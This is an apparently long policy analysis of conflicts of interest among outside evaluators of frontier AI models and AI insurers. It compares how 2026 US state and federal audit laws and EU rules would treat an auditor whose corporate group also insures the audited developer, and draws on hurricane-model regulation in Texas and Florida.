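The pilot lasts six weeks, and Transluce does not consider its access comparable to an employee's. It expects to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms it has yet to settle with OpenAI. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back for deeper work has some reason to be agreeable on the first visit, even if it earns nothing from either. Transluce's partial answer is to publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

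Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for approving assessors' staff and giving each assessor different terms. Some screening of staff is reasonable, since they will see trade secrets and information useful to attackers. But a developer that can reject individuals can reject the most critical ones, and outsiders may not be able to tell why.

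Evaluators also need employees to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

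| Evaluator | What it receives from developers | Other interest |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary access | Belongs to a government that wants AI investment |
| METR | Access and free use of models | Competes with developers for staff |
| Transluce | Access, computing and workspace at OpenAI | Hopes for a longer assessment |
| Epoch AI | Contracts with several developers | Owns AI shares |
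| Irregular | Fees | Needs repeat business |
| Apollo Research | Access and joint research with OpenAI | Offers a monitoring product |
| Goodfire | Access and joint work with OpenAI | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |
| Accenture | Fees from Anthropic | Runs a joint business group with Anthropic |

None of these interests would make an evaluator pay if a model it had approved caused harm.

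### What the January 2026 auditing paper asks for

*Frontier AI Auditing* came out eight months before the pledges. Its 48 authors, who did not necessarily agree with every claim, include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce, Epoch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the insurance start-up where Trout works. They also include Weil, who later argued for compulsory insurance in place of hired verifiers. Many of the people proposing rules for auditors therefore work for organisations the rules would govern, which gives them both expertise and a stake in the outcome.

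The paper applies its ban on direct shareholdings most strictly to lead auditors. Other members of an audit team could own shares in the developer if they disclosed them, because many experts hold such shares and former staff of a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly. A recent employee could also work on a narrow technical question under someone else's lead.

The paper proposes banning payment that depends on results, but considers this insufficient because an auditor may still want the next contract. Auditors should also avoid relying heavily on one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Suppose an auditor's only clients are five frontier developers, each paying $1 million a year, roughly the paper's estimate for a moderately thorough audit. Each client then supplies 20% of the auditor's income. Bringing that share below 15% would take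 more than $1.67 million of other income, and bringing it below 10% would take more than $5 million. The auditor might have to earn this money from consulting, which creates its own conflicts of interest. The paper acknowledges that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

The paper's main proposal is to stop auditors depending financially on the companies they audit. It called for progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. For the two most demanding of its four levels of audit, which it considers impractical today, it would require stronger independence, including payment by someone other than the developer. By late November 2026 the nonprofits were mostly covering their own costs, while Accenture was working under the arrangement the paper proposed replacing.

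These rules don't clearly cover insurance. An auditor that sold a developer a liability policy would own no shares in the developer and might earn little from the audit itself. On a strict reading, the policy could be a "direct financial stake", but the premium could equally count as income from another service, which the paper would restrict but not necessarily ban. The paper also describes insurers as users of audits, who could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models, as an underwriting standard from AIUC proposes.

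### Firms that test AI and arrange insurance

AIUC wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and combines it with audits and insurance. This follows the model of Hartford Steam Boiler, which such firms often cite.

Suppose a company sells airlines an agent that answers customers' questions. To earn an AIUC-1 certificate, the company has an accredited audit firm check its controls against the standard, and testers try to make the agent leak data or invent refund rules. If the agent passes, the company can show the certificate to airlines. The same results help an underwriter decide whether to insure the agent and at what price. Suppose the policy costs $200,000 a year and pays up to $5 million.

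A young company cannot pay many $5 million claims itself. Flo and Rudolf said insurance start-ups usually solve this by becoming managing general agents. The start-up sets the price and sometimes sells the policy, while a reinsurer backs it financially. If the start-up's commission is 20%, it earns $40,000 a year from the airline agent's policy. If the airline agent causes a $5 million loss, the insurer or reinsurer backing the policy pays.

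A start-up on these terms has a stake closer to a broker's than to Hartford Steam Boiler's. Bad underwriting could still cost it its share of profits, if its contract includes one, and the reinsurer could withdraw. Withdrawal would be serious, because Flo and Rudolf found that a new firm typically needs six to 24 months to find a reinsurer. But the risk of losing the whole business later is a weaker incentive than having to pay each claim.

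Using an outside audit firm provides some separation, but AIUC writes the standard and still has an interest in making it easier, since that would bring in more certificates and more policies. Whoever supplies the capital has the best reason to object to an easier standard. AIUC also has a tie to a developer, because Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann was an early investor. If AIUC's standard rewards customers for choosing particular models, it will influence which developers gain business.

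Armilla, another specialist in AI insurance, covers businesses that use AI and companies that sell AI products. Insurers at Lloyd's of London carry the risk. Armilla also offers performance warranties, which promise that a product will work as well as its seller claims. For example, if a tool reads 95% of invoices correctly in a test, the warranty might pay the customer if accuracy later falls below 90%. Whoever pays has a reason not to overstate the tool's accuracy, because a promise set too high leads to more claims, while the vendor would like a high figure to advertise. Combining the test with the warranty works well here because the customer can check the accuracy by counting mistakes.

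In *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, an article for Armilla, Wahl (2026) supported lower premiums for companies that get an independent assessment. He was commenting on a report from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and disclosed that a colleague had attended the workshop behind it. He also wanted insurers to help develop evaluations and standards. Insurers could contribute useful knowledge about losses, but the case of the Insurance Services Office shows what can go wrong if they gain control. Wahl accepted that methods for measuring AI risk were still immature and that demand for outside assessment was low.

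Munich Re has the most direct stake of the three. Its specialists assess an AI system before it offers cover, and it is one of the world's largest reinsurers, so it can carry the loss itself. But it uses the assessment mainly to set its prices, and it may have no duty to tell the public what it found.

### A reinsurance broker judges AI tests

Gallagher Re, the broker that arranges the Texas windstorm insurer's reinsurance, has also begun to assess AI benchmarks. *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) summarised the broker's report in June. Gallagher Re argued that standard benchmarks are "not designed to predict real-world loss". They measure whether a model gets answers right, but an insurer needs to know how it behaves when given confusing instructions. Some models have trained on the test questions, and scores on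 several benchmarks are so high that they no longer separate good risks from bad ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, scored about 98% on HumanEval, a programming test.

The broker's concern about shared models is the most important for insurance. Suppose an insurer covers 200 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss from its AI system. It expects to pay $2 million a year. If the failures are independent, it should get ten or more claims in a year less than once every 10,000 years. But if all 200 companies use the same model and a single fault makes them all fail at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $200 million. The insurer can't tell from a benchmark score whether the failures would be independent or shared.

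This argument is sound, and it also gives insurers a reason to buy more reinsurance, which Gallagher Re sells. A broker earns nothing on cover that no insurer will write, though, so Gallagher Re benefits most from risks that insurers consider serious but can still price, not simply from making AI look dangerous. It warned that insurers will charge more, cover less, or both if developers keep their strongest models away from independent testers.

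Gallagher Re gave Anthropic's Mythos, a model available only to selected partners, as its example. The UK institute, a state body that sells no insurance, had tested Mythos and found it strong at cyberattacks, then found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed about as well. Gallagher Re also praised Epoch for combining its own benchmarks with others to reduce the problem of models that have already seen the questions. An insurer that relied on Epoch would be relying on an evaluator with contracts from several developers, so the FrontierMath disclosure matters to underwriters as well as mathematicians.

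### Does any evaluator insure a frontier developer?

The organisations embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI are nonprofits, specialist laboratories and a consultancy, and none presents itself as an insurer. Armilla says its customers are businesses that deploy AI and vendors of AI products, and AIUC's standard is for AI agents. So the firms that visibly combine evaluation with insurance currently work mainly with companies further down the AI supply chain, where losses are smaller and more frequent.

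This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because liability policies are private contracts. Munich Re or another insurer could already insure part of a frontier developer's liability, and could have tested the developer's models to set the premium, without announcing either.

The start-ups had commercial reasons to begin with smaller customers. Flo and Rudolf targeted companies building legal tools. One of these, Orbital Witness, could not buy a suitable policy, so it had arranged its own cover with a specialist property insurer. Flo and Rudolf also considered asking frontier developers to supply the capital for AI insurance, which would have made the developers pay when their models failed, but concluded that developers had many good reasons to refuse.

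They also thought an organisation with experience of AI evaluation might be well placed to move into insurance or risk modelling. It could bring knowledge of frontier models that most insurers lack. If it insured a developer whose unreleased models it had examined, it would also know far more than any rival insurer that might question its price.

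## Would the AI audit laws of 2026 stop an auditor from insuring the developer?

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI work on terms they negotiated with the companies. In 2026 lawmakers began to set their own terms. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire outside auditors, California passed two laws on auditors, Connecticut created a small pilot scheme, and members of Congress introduced a federal bill. The European Union already had rules for the bodies that check some AI systems and a voluntary code for the most capable models.

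An auditor that owned shares in the developer would fail most of these tests, but it is less clear whether one that insured the developer would. The two California laws and the federal bill don't mention insurance or reinsurance. The EU's AI Act does, but only to require auditors to insure themselves against their own mistakes. The answer therefore depends on more general terms, such as "financial interest" and "independence".

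### Three test firms

Suppose three firms offer to audit the same frontier developer, each for $1 million a year.

- The standalone auditor has no other business.
- The sister company belongs to a group that also owns an insurer. That insurer has sold the developer a $500 million liability policy for $40 million a year.
- The insurer's subsidiary has a parent that sells insurance to many businesses, but not to this developer.

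An auditor that also insures would probably do so through a sister company. US states license insurers, so an audit firm cannot simply start issuing policies, and a group that wanted both businesses would normally keep them in separate companies.

The sister company's group earns 40 times as much from the policy as from the audit, and may have to pay $500 million if a court holds the developer liable. Because the group has already sold the policy, it has a reason to prefer a mild audit report. The insurer's subsidiary has a weaker reason to prefer a harsh one, because its parent may hope to insure the developer next year.

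### What counts as a financial interest?

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). The law sets requirements for a developer's safety framework, the published document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with these requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Earlier laws in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

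Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* summarises the independence clause. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the result.

The federal bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains almost the same clause. The clause would apply to frontier developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The bill defines 22 terms, but not "financial interest". LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan showed no further action by early September.

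On a narrow reading, a financial interest is something like a shareholding. The code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants defines the term as an ownership interest in a company's shares or debt securities, including a right to acquire one. Insuring a company does not give the insurer such an interest. The clause also refers to an interest "in the other", a phrase that fits a shareholder more naturally than an insurer.

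On a broad reading, one party has a financial interest in another if it stands to gain or lose money from what happens to the other. US ethics rules for federal officials use the term in roughly this way. A closer comparison is the SEC's independence rule for company auditors, which counts an insurance policy that a client issued to its auditor among the auditor's "other financial interests" in the client, with an exception for some older policies from sound insurers. A policyholder depends on the insurer's ability to pay, so it could lose money if the insurer fails.

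The SEC's example matters here because the AI clause covers a developer's financial interest in its auditor as well as the auditor's in the developer. If an auditor issued the $500 million policy itself, the developer would rely on the auditor to pay up to that amount. The developer would then have a financial interest in the auditor, even if a court doubted that the auditor had one in the developer.

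The federal clause also allows the developer to pay the auditor for its services. That permission would be unnecessary if "financial interest" covered only ownership, although it may be there only to introduce the ban on pay that depends on results. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reads the Illinois clause as barring any financial interest between the two parties except payment for the audit.

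The broad reading seems better for an auditor that issues the policy itself. A cautious developer would probably follow it anyway, because the federal bill puts the duty on the developer and sets a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. Keeping a conflicted auditor for 100 days could therefore cost the developer $100 million.

### The sister company and its insurer

The sister company is a harder case because the auditor itself has sold the developer only the audit. The federal clause covers only the developer and the "third party" that audits it. Elsewhere the bill expressly includes a developer's affiliates. Their revenue helps determine whether the developer is large enough to regulate, and emergency orders bind them. A court could infer that the drafters left affiliates out of the audit clause on purpose.

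The group's structure could then decide the case. If the auditor owned the insurer, a large claim would reduce the value of the auditor's property, so the auditor would arguably have a financial interest in the developer. If a holding company owned both, the holding company would bear the loss and the auditor's accounts would not change. The auditor's managers could face the same pressure under either structure, since the same people could appoint them and set their bonuses.

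Adding the word "affiliate" to the federal clause would not fully solve this, because the bill defines an affiliate as an entity that, "through an intermediary", controls another, is controlled by it, or shares common control with it. Taken literally, this leaves out a company's direct parent. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a more conventional definition, which covers both direct and indirect control.

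The insurer's subsidiary would probably pass, because its parent has no contract with the developer and the hope of selling one is hardly a financial interest under either reading.

The clause would also limit one arrangement that supporters of AI insurance favour. Trout would like developers to own a mutual insurer together. A developer that owned part of the mutual would have a financial interest in it on any reading of the clause, so the mutual could not carry out the yearly audits that Illinois requires. It could still insure its members and inspect them to set premiums.

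### Premiums that depend on the audit

The bans on pay that depends on results are another problem for an auditor that also insures the developer. Illinois, the federal bill and California's SB 813 all forbid making any payment conditional on the audit's findings, but an insurer normally charges more when it finds more risk.

Suppose one company both audited and insured the developer. If a harsh audit led it to raise the premium from $40 million to $60 million, the amount the developer paid its auditor would depend on the audit's result. The company could comply by ignoring the audit when it set the premium, but then it would lose the main advantage of doing both jobs, which is that the insurer knows what the auditor found.

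This argument is weaker for the sister company, because the developer pays the premium to the insurer, not the auditor. A very literal reading of the federal wording might even stop a developer from accepting an unrelated insurer's discount for a good audit. A court would probably reject that reading, because the sentence is about what the developer pays its auditor.

### Federally licensed verifiers

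The federal bill would also require any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The yearly auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework. The IVO would also judge whether the framework and the developer's other precautions were good enough, and report to the government at least every six months.

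The bill leaves it to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to define an IVO's conflicts of interest, in rules due within 180 days of enactment. The official who signs each IVO report would have to certify that the IVO had no conflicts under those rules. Specialist subcontractors, including those doing sensitive testing, would have to meet the same requirements. The Under Secretary could list insuring an assessed developer as a conflict, including through policies sold by affiliates.

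The bill instead requires an IVO to show its independence from "the artificial intelligence industry". This is awkward for any firm whose customers are AI developers. The standalone auditor might earn all its income from five of them. If the sister company's group collected $10 billion a year in premiums from all its customers, the developer's $40 million would be 0.4% of that. A test of dependence on the industry could therefore favour the sister company, even though its group has far more money at stake with this developer.

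Regulators could avoid that result by looking at both dependence and exposure. The bill gives them some of the information they would need by requiring IVOs to report their funding sources and how they earn revenue. It also requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how independent IVOs are and whether there are enough of them.

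Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the IVO model, supports the bill because it would license competing verifiers and revoke the licences of those whose work fails in practice. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. An IVO with $5 million in yearly fees would have a strong reason to avoid losing its licence. But the government would have to notice the failure first, and with a rare catastrophe it might do so only after the harm.

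The bill would remove most of the other consequences of careless work. A licensed IVO would be immune from suits over losses caused by a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception covers death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO carelessly approved a model that then destroyed $5 billion of property, the owners could not recover anything from the IVO.

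This immunity strengthens Weil's objection to hired verifiers, since by law the evaluator would have almost no money at risk. There is a reasonable case for it, though, because few firms would agree to verify a frontier model if a single mistake could cost them billions of dollars in damages, and no insurer would cover more than a fraction of that.

An IVO that insured the developer directly could try to use the immunity to refuse payment after a disaster. The immunity extends to "all claims for loss" relating to the catastrophe, which would arguably include the developer's claim on its $500 million policy, even though the IVO had been collecting $40 million a year for that policy. A court would look for a way to avoid that outcome, and the drafters probably did not imagine a verifier that also sold insurance. The sister company's insurer would not have this defence, because the immunity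 does not extend to the IVO's affiliates.

If the bill passed, it would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in the same area, expressly including third-party audits. That would probably override Illinois's yearly audit requirement. California's rules might survive because they apply to auditors rather than developers.

### California's AB 1405

California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls or processes that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

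As enacted, AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to turn down an audit if a "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" is likely, on a reasonable view, to compromise its independence or objectivity (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Reasonable pay for the audit is not by itself a prohibited interest.

This probably bars the sister company. A $500 million policy from another company in the group is easily described as an "other" relationship, even if it is not the auditor's own financial interest, and a reasonable observer could expect it to affect the auditor's judgement. The standalone auditor passes, and the insurer's subsidiary probably does too, unless its parent is negotiating a policy with the developer at the time.

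AB 1405 bars only relationships likely to impair objectivity, so the sister company could reasonably reply, as supporters of insurance do, that having money at risk makes an evaluator more careful, and that a faulty audit might cost its group $500 million, while the standalone auditor would lose at most a client. The argument would fail under the Illinois clause, which bars any financial interest, whether it helps or harms the audit. Under AB 1405 it could succeed for findings that the insurer uses privately to decide whether to renew the policy. It is weaker for a compliance audit, because the insurer may have to pay claimants who use that audit as evidence in court.

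Under AB 1405, an insurer that tests a developer's models only to set its own premium is not acting as an auditor, because the law defines an auditor as someone who assesses an AI system "on behalf of a third party". The law is less clear when an insurer asks its subsidiary to do the testing, since the subsidiary is then working for another company. Even then, the testing would be a covered audit only if it assessed controls that state law requires.

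The law also bars auditors from assessing a system or control that they substantially designed for the developer. Insurers commonly help customers prevent losses, as Hartford Steam Boiler's engineers did. If the sister company's engineers designed a developer's containment system and later audited it, they would be checking their own work. The rule does not specify whether it covers engineers employed by another company in the group.

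The legislature added the broad clause on interests late. An earlier version focused on jobs and would have barred an auditor from working for a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. A firm still may not assign someone who worked on the same matter for the developer in the previous 12 months. The final law therefore covers insurance better than the earlier version did, but does less to stop auditors from moving to the companies they audit.

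The law treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting its standards if they follow their own professional rules on independence. Those rules define a financial interest as a shareholding or similar security, but they also require accountants to consider other threats to their independence, which could include an insurance policy issued by another company in their group. An insurer could not easily use this exemption for its subsidiary, because California requires licensed accountants to hold a majority stake in an accounting firm.

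Enforcement depends on people noticing the conflict. Anyone can report an auditor through the register's website, and the state's Government Operations Agency can investigate, remove the auditor or refer the case to the Attorney General. An auditor must give the agency its business name and a description of its services, but the law does not expressly require it to list its owners or their other businesses. If the auditor's corporate group also sold the developer an unpublicised policy, the conflict might therefore go unnoticed.

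### California's SB 813

The governor signed SB 813 on the same day. It requires the Government Operations Agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating IVOs. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. According to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant identifies and manages conflicts of interest, including by "ensuring financial relationships do not impact" its judgement. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from the party it assesses.

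SB 813 therefore lets an IVO keep some conflicts as long as it controls them. The sister company could apply, disclose its affiliate's policy and promise to keep the insurer's staff away from the audit. It would also have to show that it had no operational or management dependence on the developer and that the developer did not control its conclusions. The statute does not list financial dependence alongside operational and management dependence, although the general rule on conflicts would cover some of it. The standalone auditor and the insurer's subsidiary could also qualify.

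The agency could still be stricter. When it writes procedures for suspending an IVO, it must consider, among other grounds, "conflicts of interest that impair independence." Each IVO must also report every year on changes in its funding that bear on its independence.

AB 1405 and SB 813 will overlap once AB 1405's registration rule begins in 2029. An IVO that audits a developer's compliance with state law will have to register and meet the tougher test on interests. An IVO that only tests models for dangerous abilities may not have to, because SB 813 expressly does not require IVOs to do compliance audits. The sister company could then be designated as an IVO to test a developer's models but barred from auditing the same developer's compliance.

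Earlier versions of SB 813 had provisions on conflicts of interest and certificates that are not in the final law. The Attorney General would have designated the verifiers and written conflict-of-interest rules for them, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. A certificate would have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim would have had to rebut. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* describes a version that would have weighed an applicant's independence from the AI industry.

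However, an audit can help a developer in court. Having had an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from the developer's AI, though it does not decide the case. This gives a group that owns both the auditor and the developer's insurer a second reason to want the audit to go well. Suppose victims bring a $500 million claim with a 50% chance of success, and the audit cuts that chance to 40%. The insurer's expected payout would fall from $250 million to $200 million, saving the group $50 million, or 50 years of audit fees.

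### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut enacted its AI law in May 2026 (Hunton, *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*, 2026). Most of the law covers subjects such as chatbots and hiring, but one section creates a pilot scheme in which private verifiers check companies' compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's official analysis of the bill (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers, and an outside institute will evaluate the results. BABL AI (2026), which sells AI audits, gives the starting date as 1 July 2027.

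The analysis's summary of the pilot does not mention what other business a verifier may do, so the department's approvals will probably matter most in deciding whether a verifier's sister company can insure the developer. The department can approve at most five verifiers, so officials can look closely at who owns each applicant. Weil notes that certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. A group that both certified and insured the company would therefore gain from a favourable certificate, much as it would under SB 813.

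Virginia has not gone as far. It has only directed a state commission to study the IVO model.

### European rules

Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities approve organisations called notified bodies to check certain high-risk AI systems, such as some biometric systems, before companies sell them. Notified bodies do not certify general-purpose models, so Article 31, which has set rules for these bodies since August 2025, does not govern frontier audits and serves here only as a comparison.

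Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the system's provider, the provider's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The Act defines operators as those who make, import, distribute or use AI systems or represent the provider, so insuring a system does not make a company an operator. A more general rule bars the body, its senior managers and its assessors from any activity, particularly consultancy, that might conflict with their independence of judgement.

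That general rule would probably stop a notified body from insuring a provider directly. Whether it would stop a sister company is again less certain, because the rule covers what the body and its own people do, and another company in the group issued the policy. National authorities could rely instead on the basic requirement of independence from the provider, or on a duty to have procedures that protect impartiality. The insurer's subsidiary should pass if it has such procedures.

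Article 31 also requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance for their assessments, unless the state accepts liability. If a notified body negligently approves a faulty system and a court holds it responsible for the harm, its insurer pays, so the insurer has a reason to check that the body works carefully. This insurance gives the body no stake in the provider. The US federal bill, by contrast, would leave a licensed IVO with little liability to insure.

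The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more relevant to frontier models. It is voluntary, though a developer that does not follow it must show another way that it complies with the AI Act. Developers that signed the safety chapter agreed to use independent outside evaluators, as well as their own tests, for models that may pose systemic risks. They can skip the outside evaluators if the model is similar to one they have shown to be safe, or if a proper search finds nobody qualified.

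The code treats evaluators as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and the developer does not control their conclusions. All three test firms could meet this definition. The sister company's group would lose $40 million in premiums if the developer left, but it collects $10 billion in premiums a year, so it would not depend on the developer. The group could still have to pay a $500 million claim, which a test of dependence does not cover.

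### The answers compared

| Law or code | Status | Standalone auditor | Sister company of the developer's insurer | Subsidiary of an insurer with no policy on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits from January 2028 | Allowed | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | In House committees in September 2026 | Allowed | Unclear | Probably allowed |
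| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Same bill | Allowed with a licence | Depends on regulations | Depends on regulations |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026; registration from January 2029 | Allowed | Probably barred | Probably allowed |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 | Allowed | Allowed if it manages the conflict | Allowed |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted May 2026; starts July 2027 | Allowed with approval | Unsettled | Unsettled |
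| EU AI Act, Article 31 | Applies since August 2025, but not to general-purpose models | Allowed | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; published July 2025 | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |

These answers change if the group reinsures the developer's risk instead of insuring it. Suppose an unrelated insurer issues the $500 million policy and passes 80% of the risk to a reinsurer in the same group as the auditor. The group could then lose $400 million, but its only contract with the developer would be the audit. The Illinois and federal clauses would be harder to apply, because they depend on a financial interest between the auditor and the developer. AB 1405 would still have a good chance of applying if anyone knew about the conflict, but reinsurance contracts are private, and even the developer might not know which companies had reinsured its policy.

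A broker would be even harder to exclude. If the auditor's affiliate had arranged the $40 million policy for a 10% commission, it would have earned $4 million, four times the audit fee. It would have owned no part of the developer and lost nothing from a claim, so the financial-interest clauses might not have applied. The Texas windstorm law is much narrower than any of these laws, but it explicitly covers both reinsurance and brokers.

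## How could a separation rule be written, and what would it cost?

Anyone drafting a clearer rule than those in the Texas windstorm law and the AI audit laws has to decide which firms to restrict, which stakes to count and how a regulator would find them. The strictest rules are often the easiest to enforce, but they are the most likely to leave too few qualified people to do the work.

### Bars on doing both jobs

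A full bar would stop any firm that insures, reinsures or sells a type of risk from evaluating it for anyone. Regulators would need little evidence to enforce it, because insurers and brokers already hold public licences that an official could check against a list of evaluators. A corporate group could evade the bar by moving its modellers into an unlicensed sister company, unless the bar covered the whole group. A group-wide bar would force Aon and Gallagher to give up either broking or modelling, including modelling for clients that buy no reinsurance through them.

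A same-client bar lets a firm both evaluate and insure companies, but not the same company. It keeps more evaluators in the market than a full ban would and still removes the most direct stake. It is harder to enforce, because the regulator has to know who insures each evaluated company, and insurance contracts are private. The company's insurance broker could solve this by filing a confidential list of the company's insurers and reinsurers every year.

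Two groups could also get round a same-client bar by trading favours. Group A could audit a developer that group B insures, while group B audits one that group A insures. Neither would have a stake in the developer it audits, but each would have a reason to audit the other's customer leniently. A regulator could look for pairs of firms that keep appearing together, but this would show only that they had an opportunity to collude.

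Texas puts the duty on the buyer instead. This is cheap to enforce when a regulator already supervises the buyer, and it reaches foreign suppliers that the state could not license. The regulator can check compliance using the contracts and a signed statement from each supplier. The rule is much weaker when the buyer benefits from the supplier's conflict of interest. A Texas insurer has little reason to want an inflated estimate, but an AI developer might welcome its insurer's sister company as its auditor, and would not look hard for conflicts.

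### Limits on shares and staff moves

A shareholding limit stops a risk bearer from gaining control of an evaluator, or an evaluator from owning part of the company it assesses. The EU's 5% and 10% limits for rating agencies are the most developed example. The weakness of such limits is that the same percentage can represent very different sums of money.

Suppose a reinsurer owns 8% of a model firm that makes $100 million a year in profit, so its share is $8 million. If it also sells $4 billion of storm cover a year, and higher loss estimates increase those sales by 2%, it collects another $80 million in premiums, though it also takes on more risk. The reinsurer's interest in high estimates comes from its main business, and the shares matter because they might let it influence the model. A limit should therefore count board seats and veto rights as well as shares.

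Owners can also stay just below a limit. Three reinsurers with 4.9% each would together hold 14.7%, and insurers once jointly controlled the Insurance Services Office. The regulator would need a register of the firm's ultimate owners, because the name on a share certificate may be that of a bank or a holding company.

Cooling-off periods apply to people and firms that change roles. A modeller who hopes to join a reinsurer next month has a reason to please it, and a one-year ban on taking the job weakens that reason. Employment records provide evidence of breaches. The usual ways around the ban are joining a sister company, working as a consultant, or accepting the job now and starting when the ban ends.

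Cooling-off periods strain a small field. If 200 people can test frontier models well and 30 of them change employers each year, a 12-month ban on related work could keep about 15% of the 200 from the work they do best at any given time. The ban may also discourage people from becoming evaluators, because leaving would be harder.

### Walls, disclosure and central payment

A wall lets one group keep both businesses but separates the staff, as banks do with securities analysts. Modellers would take no instructions from salespeople, and underwriters could not open the evaluators' files. This can stop an explicit order to change a finding. It does less to prevent influence from a chief executive who supervises both sides, or bias in an analyst who knows which result would please the group. The regulator needs the power to inspect emails, access logs and pay records without warning, because the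 group holds all of this evidence.

Disclosure leaves the stake in place and relies on readers to allow for it. Firms can evade a disclosure rule by defining conflicts narrowly or describing them too vaguely for anyone to judge their size. Investors could have looked up the ties between Moody's and its large shareholders, but they do not seem to have discounted the ratings. The other designs still need disclosure, because a regulator cannot enforce a limit on stakes it does not know about.

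A third party could also choose and pay the evaluator. In Gujarat, assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally, together with checks and accuracy bonuses, cut false pollution readings by about 80%. For frontier AI, a public body could collect a levy from developers and use it to pay the auditors it assigns, so no auditor would lose money by upsetting a developer. If five developers each paid $2 million a year, the fund would have $10 million a year.

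Paying auditors centrally does not remove an insurer's stake unless the body that assigns them checks for it. A developer could also offer the auditor consulting work, or reject its staff on security grounds until a friendlier team arrived, so the body would need to record every rejection and the reason for it. It would also need enough expertise to judge which auditors are qualified, and developers would have a strong interest in who ran it.

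### Florida checks the models

Florida places few restrictions on modellers' other businesses and instead reviews their models. The state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995 to assess the computer models that insurers use to justify their rates, according to the commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). Under the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), an insurer filing for a rate must use methods or models the commission has found accurate or reliable, and may not adjust them.

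The commission has six groups of standards, which it revises every two years:

- General standards cover the modeller's staff and the scope of the model.
- Meteorological standards cover the storms and their winds.
- Statistical standards cover uncertainty and how well the model reproduces past losses.
- Vulnerability standards cover damage to buildings.
- Actuarial standards cover deductibles, policy limits and probable maximum loss.
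- Computer standards cover the software and its security.

A modeller first submits documents and test results. A team of meteorologists, statisticians, engineers, actuaries and computer scientists then visits its offices to check data and code. The team also watches the model run live, so that the modeller cannot adjust it just to produce the desired results. The State Board of Administration, which manages state investments, chooses and contracts with these experts, taking conflicts of interest into account.

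Modellers would not reveal trade secrets in front of competitors, so the commission discusses them in a closed session. The state records the session but makes no transcript, and the modeller collects everyone's notes at the end. The commission then votes in public on each group of standards. Approval under the 2025 standards lasts until November 2029. Verisk, Moody's RMS and their predecessors have gone through versions of this process since the 1990s, which suggests that outside experts can repeatedly inspect trade secrets without the modellers withdrawing.

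The law does not exclude risk bearers from the commission. Four of its 12 seats go to:

- the official who runs the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state fund that reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses;
- an actuary from that fund's advisory council;
- the head of Citizens, the state-backed property insurer, or a deputy;
- an actuary from a private insurer with at least 1% of the state's homeowners' premiums.

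The other members are the state's insurance consumer advocate, the head of emergency management, an actuary from the insurance regulator and five university experts. The catastrophe fund also pays the commission's expenses. Members must withdraw when they, a relative, a business associate or an employer would directly gain or lose money from a decision. The commission accepts that more general conflicts are "inherent" in the expertise it needs.

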